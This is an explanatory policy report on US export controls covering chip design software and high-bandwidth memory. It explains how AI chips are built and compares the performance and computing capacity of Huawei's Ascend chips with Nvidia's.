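# Export controls on chip design software and high-bandwidth memory, and China's gap in AI chip performance

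## How an AI chip is designed and built, and how export controls work

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has tightened its controls on advanced semiconductors bound for China since 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the aims as keeping the American lead in chips, computing and AI, and slowing the rise of Chinese competitors. The United States already restricts some electronic design automation (EDA) software and most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), both of which are used to make AI chips, and there are proposals to restrict more. Engineers use EDA software to design a chip, check it and prepare it for manufacture. HBM is a stack of memory dies, each a single piece of silicon circuitry, that sits beside the processor and feeds it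 data fast.

An AI chip is a package built to train or run AI models. It combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of memory. Anyone judging a proposal for tighter controls has to estimate how much it would hold back Chinese AI chips and how long Chinese firms would need to find a substitute.

"Closing the gap" has two senses in this debate, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in favour of stricter rules, uses both. It argues that American policymakers should close the gaps in HBM controls, while a Chinese memory maker is trying to close its gap with Korean and American rivals. A gap in the rules, or loophole, is a lawful or unlawful route by which a controlled item still reaches China. The performance gap is the difference between Chinese and American AI chips, per chip or in total output. Supporters of the controls want to close loopholes to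 preserve the performance gap.

### Designing the chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages between the first plan and volume production. Planners set targets for speed, power draw, silicon area, cost and launch date. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and decide how much data must move between the blocks and to memory. After that, engineers describe what the circuits do on each tick of the chip's clock, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. This description is called register transfer level (RTL) code.

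Design teams write only about 20–30% of the RTL from scratch. They license the rest as ready-made circuit blocks, some of them from EDA vendors. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) lists HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, among the key blocks in Cadence's catalogue. A designer cut off from an EDA vendor can therefore lose access to circuit blocks as well as software.

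Verification, or checking that the design does what it should, takes up to 70% of the effort. Simulators run the RTL against millions of generated test cases. Formal tools prove mathematically that a given property holds for every possible input, though they work poorly on large blocks. Emulators use racks of special hardware to imitate the whole chip, fast enough to start an operating system months before the real chip exists. Verification is worth the expense because a mistake found after manufacture costs far more. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second attempt at the most advanced chips costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months.

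Once the RTL is frozen, synthesis software translates it into a network of logic gates. Place-and-route software gives each gate a position on the die and draws the wires between them. Signoff tools then check that every signal arrives on time, that power reaches every transistor, and that the factory can make the shapes in the layout. AMD's MI455X, an AI chip due in 2026, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, and nobody can lay out anything of that size by hand. By Kundojjala and colleagues' account, manual design stopped being possible at the 65 nm process node. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers mean newer ones.)

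Their estimates of who supplies each kind of tool show how few alternatives a designer has:

| Step | What the tool does | Leading products |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the RTL against test cases | Synopsys VCS 45–50%, Cadence Xcelium 40–45% |
| Emulation | Imitates the whole chip in hardware | Cadence Palladium 55–60%, Synopsys ZeBu 35–40% |
| Synthesis | Turns RTL into logic gates | Synopsys Design Compiler 84–85% |
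| Timing signoff | Checks that signals arrive on time | Synopsys PrimeTime over 90% |
| Physical verification | Checks the layout against the factory's rules | Siemens Calibre over 85% |

Shares of the whole EDA market are less informative and depend on what the analyst counts. The market research firm TrendForce forecast 2025 shares of 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens, or 75% in total. Kundojjala and colleagues put the combined share above 85%, partly because they include Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025. Their revenue figures are about $8 billion for Synopsys (roughly 44% of the market), $5.3 billion for Cadence (29%) and $2.2–2.5 billion for Siemens (13%), in a market of about $18 billion that also includes circuit blocks and emulators.

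It is less clear whether the American hold is weakening. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch and Junusova, which the EDA industry's own trade body helped fund, describes a slow decline in the American share of chip design and EDA. TrendForce's figures show no such decline. Its *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) put the three vendors' combined share at the same 75% in 2021, with Synopsys and Cadence in swapped positions.

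### Why the software depends on the factory

Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry gives them a process design kit (PDK). *PDKs*, an article by Dagastine for the foundry GlobalFoundries, defines a PDK as a collection of files that describe a manufacturing process to the design software. One kit can contain tens of thousands of files and take up hundreds of gigabytes.

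Each later design step uses a different part of the kit. Synthesis software picks gates from a catalogue of standard cells, small pre-drawn circuits whose speed and power use the foundry has measured. Place-and-route software needs the outline of each cell and the position of its pins. Timing tools need data on how much every wire slows a signal, and on how transistors behave when they come out of the factory slightly fast or slow. Physical verification needs the design rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nm. Without the kit, design software cannot check whether a layout would work or could be manufactured.

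Foundries and EDA vendors prepare these files together, starting about two years before production. Early versions are based only on computer simulation, later ones use measurements from test chips, and customers use version 1.0 for production. Intel's customers had version 0.3 of the kit for its 18A process in September 2022. Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024, and its first 18A processors went on sale in January 2026. In *Process Design Kits* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an Intel engineer says that customers miss part of a new process's benefit if the design tools don't support its features. Synopsys, an EDA vendor, published that remark and has a commercial interest in it, but the 18A dates are consistent with it.

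The foundry also decides which checking software it will accept. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Siemens' Calibre before they take a design. A new design program, Chinese or otherwise, must therefore work well, and its developer must also persuade a foundry to write and certify files for it. Chinese foundries make that decision for the chips they manufacture.

### Making the logic die, the memory and the package

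At tapeout, the design team sends the foundry a layout file of several gigabytes. The foundry turns it into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. Manufacturing takes two to four months and involves thousands of steps. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so most teams budget for at least one corrected version. Printing machines can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die, so the largest AI chips combine several dies.

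A fast logic die is of little use if it has to wait for data. In 1994 William Wulf and Sally McKee gave the name "memory wall" to the problem that processors were speeding up much faster than the memory that supplied them. Ordinary DRAM, a computer's working memory, sits in separate chips some distance from the processor on the circuit board, and only a limited number of wires fit between them. HBM stacks DRAM dies, links them with tiny vertical connections through the silicon, and places the stack right next to the logic die. Stacking fits a lot of memory into the small area where very short, dense wiring is possible, and it also saves power.

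High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has more bandwidth than standard memory mostly because it has more data lines. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that moves between memory and the logic die per second, equals the number of data lines times the rate of each line. A standard DDR5 memory module has 64 data lines and delivers about 51 gigabytes per second when each line runs at 6.4 billion bits per second. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 lines and delivers about 819 gigabytes per second at the same rate per line. According to AI Frontiers, HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

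Memory companies make HBM stacks in their own plants, apart from the logic dies, so a government can restrict HBM separately. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring in it, and seals them into one unit. Each AI chip needs its full set of stacks, so when HBM is short, extra logic dies don't increase output. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so a million stacks are enough for 125,000 chips, or 87,500 if the packaging yield (the share of units that work) is 70%, as AI Frontiers assumes.

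Three companies make almost all of the world's HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). SK hynix had 64% a year earlier, and Samsung may have overtaken it in the third quarter. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that the investment research firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. The estimate is based on regional export statistics, so it is uncertain which of the two Korean firms leads, but together they clearly hold most of the market.

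### The Chinese firms

Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and Cambricon also designs AI chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, makes logic dies. Empyrean sells chip design software. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, no vendor outside the big three has more than 5% of the market in any core category of this software.

Two more firms, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), make memory. YMTC is known for flash, which keeps data when the power is off. CXMT makes DRAM and is China's main prospective supplier of HBM. It took 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year before, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. CXMT is much weaker in HBM. In February 2026, AI Frontiers described it as producing the second generation, which Korean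 firms first made in 2016, while developing the third.

### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, under which a seller must get BIS's approval before shipping. If BIS applies a "presumption of denial", it will usually refuse, while under case-by-case review it may approve. A licence requirement does not always stop sales. In 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip scaled down to meet earlier US limits. In August of that year, BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

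The Entity List attaches licence requirements to named foreign organisations. BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers for the military and for nuclear activities. Cadence still sold the university EDA tools between 2015 and 2021. In July 2025 it pleaded guilty and accepted penalties of about $213 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. One weakness of listing organisations by name is that businesses can change hands. Huawei, on the list since 2019, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

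A foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS applied one to Huawei, so firms anywhere in the world that used American software or equipment to make chips for Huawei came under the controls. A Taiwanese foundry, for example, needed the US government's permission to fill Huawei's orders.

Extending controls to foreign companies matters more for HBM than for EDA. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together earn about 83% of HBM revenue, according to Counterpoint, so a control limited to American companies would bind only Micron. In EDA, Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens' EDA business grew out of an American company, Mentor Graphics. All three confirmed in 2025 that they had received a Commerce Department notice about sales to China, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA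 Giants* (2025).

HBM is also easier to stockpile than EDA software. Buyers who expect a rule can stock up on HBM before it takes effect. EDA vendors now sell mostly time-limited licences, so a customer that stops paying loses access to the software.

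## How far Chinese AI chips trail American ones

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and about a seventh of its peak computing speed. Compared with Rubin, which succeeded the B300 in 2026, it has less than a fifth of the bandwidth and about a seventeenth of the speed. The size of the gap therefore depends on which chips and which measure are compared, and that choice should depend on the work the chips will do.

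### Computing speed

US export rules measure a chip's computing speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length roughly corrects for this. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, can do 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the H100 does 989 trillion, which gives almost the same TPP.

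Huawei's main chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. In a Huawei keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave the combined speed of 384 of these chips as up to 300 PFLOPS (300,000 trillion operations per second), or about 781 trillion per chip. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the figure presumably refers to 16-bit operations, which would make the chip's TPP about 12,500. The 950 series does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 8,000. McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei's 2026 chips thus score lower than its 2025 chip.

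Analysts often divide a chip's speed by the H100's and express the result in H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the 910C at 0.76, close to the 0.79 that Xu's figure implies. The 950 comes to 0.51. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 170,000 Cambricon chips as about 44,000 H100s, or 0.26 each. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead over the 950 will reach 17.5 times, which implies about 35 PFLOPS at 4 bits for Rubin, or a TPP of 140,000.

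| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Memory type | Process node | Basis of the TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | HBM2E | 7 nm | Calculated from Huawei's figure for 384 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | HiBL 1.0 (Huawei's own) | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | Huawei's specification |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | HiZQ 2.0 (Huawei's own) | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | Huawei's specification |
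| Cambricon, average chip | 4,100 | – | – | – | – | Calculated from ChinaTalk's estimate |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | HBM3 | TSMC 4N | Nvidia's specification |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | HBM3E | TSMC 4N | Nvidia's specification |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | HBM4 | TSMC N3P (3 nm class) | Calculated from Epoch AI's ratio |

The memory sizes and bandwidths in the table are makers' specifications, and none of the speeds comes from a test. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, assessed the 910C in practice and found that it performs 60% as well as an H100. Its specifications imply that it would perform 76–79% as well.

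Products can also fall short of what their makers announced. Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which does 1.56 PFLOPS at 4 bits and has 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Xu had promised 2 PFLOPS for the chip. The card's TPP is about 6,200.

The gap also depends on bit length. At 4 bits, the B300 does 13.5 PFLOPS and the 950 does 2, a ratio of 6.75. At 8 bits the ratio is about 5, since Cottier and Bye count a B300 as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. Four-bit numbers are less precise, so the larger ratio applies only to work that doesn't need the extra precision.

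Price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. Nobody has an authoritative price for the 950DT, so these ratios could easily be wrong.

### Memory bandwidth and the speed of answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest designs, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, the chip reads 70 GB per token. An H100 moves 3.35 TB per second, so it can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens a second, for one user. The limits for the other chips are about 23 tokens a second for the 950PR, which moves 1.6 TB per second, 57 for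 the 950DT and 314 for Rubin.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits raises these limits. According to TrendForce, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the 950PR's limit doubles to about 46 tokens a second. At 16 bits, the model doesn't fit on a single 950PR or H100. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which further reduces the data read from memory.

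Operators usually serve many users at once. If a chip handles 100 users' requests in one batch, it reads the parameters once and produces 100 tokens, so an H100 could in theory approach 4,800 tokens a second in total. In larger batches, arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, so an H100 can't exceed roughly 14,000 tokens a second at 8 bits, and a 950DT can't exceed 7,000. By this calculation, the 950DT is about 20% faster than an H100 when each serves a handful of users, and half as fast when each serves several hundred. In practice, the chip also has to store and read each user's conversation separately, so batches reach memory limits sooner.

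Training resembles the large-batch case because the chip processes many tokens at once, and computing speed and the links between chips matter more than memory bandwidth. The same is true of prefill, when a model processes the user's prompt. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for training and for decode, when the model produces its answer.

Nvidia's scaled-down H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running AI models for users because of its high memory bandwidth.

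The 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic dies and have the same TPP, but the version with slower memory has 40% of the other's bandwidth. An assessor who looks only at TPP would therefore miss much of the effect of an HBM control.

### What causes the gap

Part of the gap comes from the process node. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process used for Rubin fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Epoch AI expects the twofold difference in density to last through 2030.

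Huawei also uses less silicon per chip. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C had two of about 665 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, have two dies near the maximum size of roughly 850 mm². Huawei probably uses smaller dies to improve yield, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on 137 mm² phone chips would have a 12% yield on 800 mm² dies. On the same assumption, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 18% of 665 mm² dies.

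If Rubin's dies are as large as Blackwell's, density and area together account for a factor of about four in the 17.5-fold gap. The remaining factor of about four would have to come from design, which covers the layout of the arithmetic circuits, the clock speed, the power budget and the paths that carry data around the die. This division is rough because a better process also lets designers raise the clock speed without using more power.

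Weaker memory also lowers the performance of Chinese chips. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and Huawei's 950PR has half the memory bandwidth that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists for the 910C, which used Korean HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI suspects it is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and has less bandwidth, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

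Huawei's next chips depend most on packaging. The company plans to quadruple computing speed between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise by only about 20%, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Every added die or memory stack can fail, and a failed package wastes all the good parts inside it. Nvidia can also use larger packages, since TSMC plans to increase its largest from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

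Weak software keeps Huawei's chips from reaching their rated speed. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA, and Huawei's through a newer one called CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese platforms as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Software can make a large difference even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites measurements in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

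The evidence on training is mixed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. At its September conference, Huawei said that clusters of 100,000 chips now use 35% of their theoretical speed in training, up from 20% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If Huawei's figures are right, better networking and software have added 75% to the useful output of the same chips.

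### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so that they work like one computer, while Nvidia's comparable product links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The Huawei system is about as fast as 290 H100s and the Blackwell rack about as fast as 180, so Huawei gets 1.6 times the speed from 5.3 times as many chips. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has roughly twice the total TPP of the Huawei system.

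Xu also announced a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips for late 2026. It fills 160 cabinets and, by Xu's comparison, has 6.7 times the computing power of a Rubin rack, but it uses 114 times as many chips. (Xu gave the ratio as 56.8 because Nvidia was then counting each die as a separate chip.) In July 2026 Huawei showed a working version with 1,024 chips, according to 董 in *华为全联接大会*. Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, lists a next-generation system with the same total speed as the 8,192-chip design but only 4,096 chips, all Ascend 960s.

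Reports disagree about which system Huawei's figure of more than 1,000 deployments refers to. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) and 李 say it refers to 910C systems, while 董 says 950 systems. The 910C is far more plausible. A thousand full-size 910C systems would take 384,000 chips, and Cottier and Bye cite an estimate of 907,000 sold by March 2026. A thousand 950 systems, even in the 1,024-chip version, would need about a million chips in the first year of production.

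Larger systems also have weaker connections. All 72 chips in an Nvidia Blackwell rack can send data at full speed at the same time. The chips in the CloudMatrix 384 can too, but at less than half the speed per chip. In the 8,192-chip system, distant chips share links, so the software must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

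Connecting more chips also takes more power, partly for the network. The CloudMatrix 384 needs 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. For the Ascend 960 system, Huawei developed an optical component to replace 48,000 such modules. 董 reports that the change saves more than 550 kilowatts per system.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profiles a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. By this estimate, Huawei needs around 60% more power than a four-year-old Nvidia product for the same rated speed.

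The next building at Horinger will hold 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for it, based on cooling equipment and chip specifications, implies about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China has abundant electricity, so power may limit Huawei less than it would limit an American company, but electricity still adds to the cost. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

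### Total computing capacity

Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Horinger to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs. From these they estimated how much power the buildings could support, then how many chips Huawei could have installed by the date each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The interval for that share is about 3% to 12%, if the Colossus 2 figure is treated as exact.

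Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. DeepSeek reportedly plans to build another of about the same capacity, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

The gap in total computing power between the two countries is smaller than the gap between their largest sites. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models and their users need, came to almost the same number.

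| Source of China's computing capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 |

Chinese-made chips supply about a third of this, and less than 5% of the world total. Controls on EDA software and HBM directly affect only that third. ChinaTalk is least certain about the rented capacity, because cloud companies don't disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers.

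### Whether the gap is growing

The gap in peak computing speed per chip has grown quickly. In December 2025, McGuire put Nvidia's lead at about five times and expected it to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expected 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin chip widened the gap to that size sooner. In November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported Rubin's first quarter of sales in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. By early December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

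The gap may shrink for a while in 2027. Huawei has moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT, which should be twice as fast as the 950, from the end of that year to the first quarter. If it ships on time, Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's chip. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, has reportedly been delayed to 2028, and Epoch AI expects it to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the 960.

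The gap in memory bandwidth has followed a similar path but is smaller. Nvidia's B300 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, and its newer Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei plans 14.4 TB/s for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra is 31 TB/s, which would reduce Nvidia's lead to about 2.2 times. Huawei can reach 14.4 TB/s only if its suppliers produce large quantities of memory that performs between HBM3E and HBM4.

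The gap in years is fairly stable. The 950DT has about half the computing speed of a chip from 2022. The Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips around then, but Nvidia will reportedly do so in 2028 with its Feynman generation.

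The absolute gap in total capacity is widening. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even though Huawei's output is rising. The Horinger data center should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. China's share of the world total is harder to predict because foreign chips make up two-thirds of its capacity, and their supply depends on what Chinese companies can import, smuggle or rent.

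## What is already controlled and what the proposals would add

BIS has required licences for some EDA software since 2022 and for almost all HBM since December 2024, so China can no longer buy both freely, contrary to a common assumption. An assessment of a new proposal should therefore count only the restrictions it would add. Otherwise, it will include a drop in supply that has already happened.

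BIS can require a licence based on what an item is and where it is going, what the buyer will do with it, or who the buyer is. It applies all three kinds of control to EDA software.

### Design software

In August 2022, BIS announced a control on software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs). In a GAAFET, the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces leakage at very small sizes. The software is listed as 3D006 on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of restricted goods, software and know-how. In June 2026, the EDA industry's trade body, the ESD Alliance (2026), still included the control among the main licence requirements in an overview for exporters.

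The GAAFET control does little to hold back the AI chips that Chinese firms make now. SMIC's 7 nm-class process doesn't use GAAFETs, and neither does the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. The control will matter more once a Chinese foundry can make GAAFETs.

Two software controls from December 2024 are closer to Huawei's current work. Item 3D992 covers design software for packages that combine several dies, such as the Ascend 950. Item 3D993 includes software for multipatterning, which prints one layer of a chip in several exposures to get finer lines than one exposure allows. SMIC relies on multipatterning for its 7 nm chips, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis of the rules by the think tank CSIS. CSIS counts 3D992 among the items BIS controls for all of China.

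The widest restriction on EDA software depends on how the software will be used. A seller needs a licence for any American EDA software if it knows that the customer will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security spelled this out in its main rule of December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. AI chips for SMIC's 7 nm process are advanced-node chips, so the requirement applies to them even if the designer isn't on the Entity List and the software is unrelated to GAAFETs.

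Much depends on what the seller knows, which in law includes what it has reason to know. The Congressional Research Service points out that this standard still limits companies' liability. An EDA vendor that helps a customer set up SMIC's 7 nm design kit can hardly claim not to know which factory the customer has chosen, but a customer that does this work alone may never tell the vendor.

BIS is stricter about factories. A vendor that knows a Chinese plant makes chips, but not whether they are advanced, still needs a licence for chip-related software that the plant will use, according to ESD Alliance.

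Requiring a licence for all sales of chip design (EDA) software to China would remove the weakness in the present rules for design firms, which is that they depend on what a firm plans to do with the software. It would also cover designers of older and simpler chips, whom the present rules mostly do not affect.

Firms on the Entity List, such as Huawei, need a licence whatever they plan to design. In December 2024, BIS also clarified that a software key, a code that unlocks a program or renews the right to use it, has the same classification as the program itself.

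Suppose a Chinese chip design firm legally buys EDA software with a one-year key, and BIS then puts the firm on the Entity List. The vendor can't send the next key without a licence, even though the software is already on the firm's computers. If BIS has licensed the software, that licence normally covers the keys until the licence expires. The clarification doesn't change BIS's policies on keys that switch on dormant features in a program already in use.

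The existing controls may not cover online use of chip design software. In the ESD Alliance overview, lawyers from Covington & Burling said that providing software as a service does not inherently involve an export. Downloading the program, or creating technology with it, may still require a licence. If a proposal only adds programs to the control list, a Chinese designer might still be able to run them on a server abroad, so an assessor should check whether it covers remote use.

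### The HBM threshold

The December 2024 rule was the first to restrict HBM for China as a whole. It took effect on 2 December, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. It created item 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB per second) ÷ area of the stack (square millimetres)

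If the stack is inside a larger package, the exporter uses the package's area to calculate bandwidth density. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. The agency chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers use more, smaller stacks. The rule also covers memory that does not meet the industry's HBM standards if it exceeds the threshold.

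An HBM2 stack has 1,024 data lines. At 2 billion bits per second on each line, it delivers 1,024 × 2 ÷ 8 = 256 GB per second. The stack measures about 7.75 by 11.87 mm, or 92 mm², so its bandwidth density is 256 ÷ 92 = 2.8 GB per second per mm².

An HBM3E stack that carries 9.6 billion bits per second on each line delivers 1,229 GB per second. It measures about 11 by 11 mm, or 121 mm², so its bandwidth density is 10.2 GB per second per mm², five times the threshold.

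| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Above 2? | Below 3.3, the limit for the licence exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, 2.0 billion bits/s per line | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM2, 2.4 billion bits/s per line | 307 | 92 | 3.3 | Yes | No, by a small margin |
| HBM2E, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C | 400 | 110 | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| HBM3E, 9.6 billion bits/s per line | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 | Yes | No |

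The stack areas are approximate and vary between products, but this hardly affects the first test. The slower HBM2 stack would have to be larger than 128 mm² to fall outside the control, and the HBM3E stack larger than 614 mm². The margins are small at the 3.3 threshold, so an exporter would need the exact dimensions.

### The licence exception and HBM inside finished chips

The rule sets the control threshold at 2, although CSIS gives it as 3.3. The 3.3 figure comes from a licence exception, which allows some sales without an individual licence. A stack with a density between 2 and 3.3 needs a licence unless the sale meets every condition of the exception.

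The conditions are demanding. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or an allied country. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, not through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant. The packaging can't be done at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips.

If an American or allied company runs the packaging plant, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the finished chips to their designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM units inside. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter has to resolve the discrepancy before it sends the chips on or ships more HBM to the companies involved. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

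The exception doesn't help Huawei's Ascend business because the finished product must stay below the performance thresholds that BIS uses for AI chips, with a narrow exemption for work under a temporary licence. The threshold of 2 therefore applies to memory for a Chinese AI chip, and even HBM2 needs a licence.

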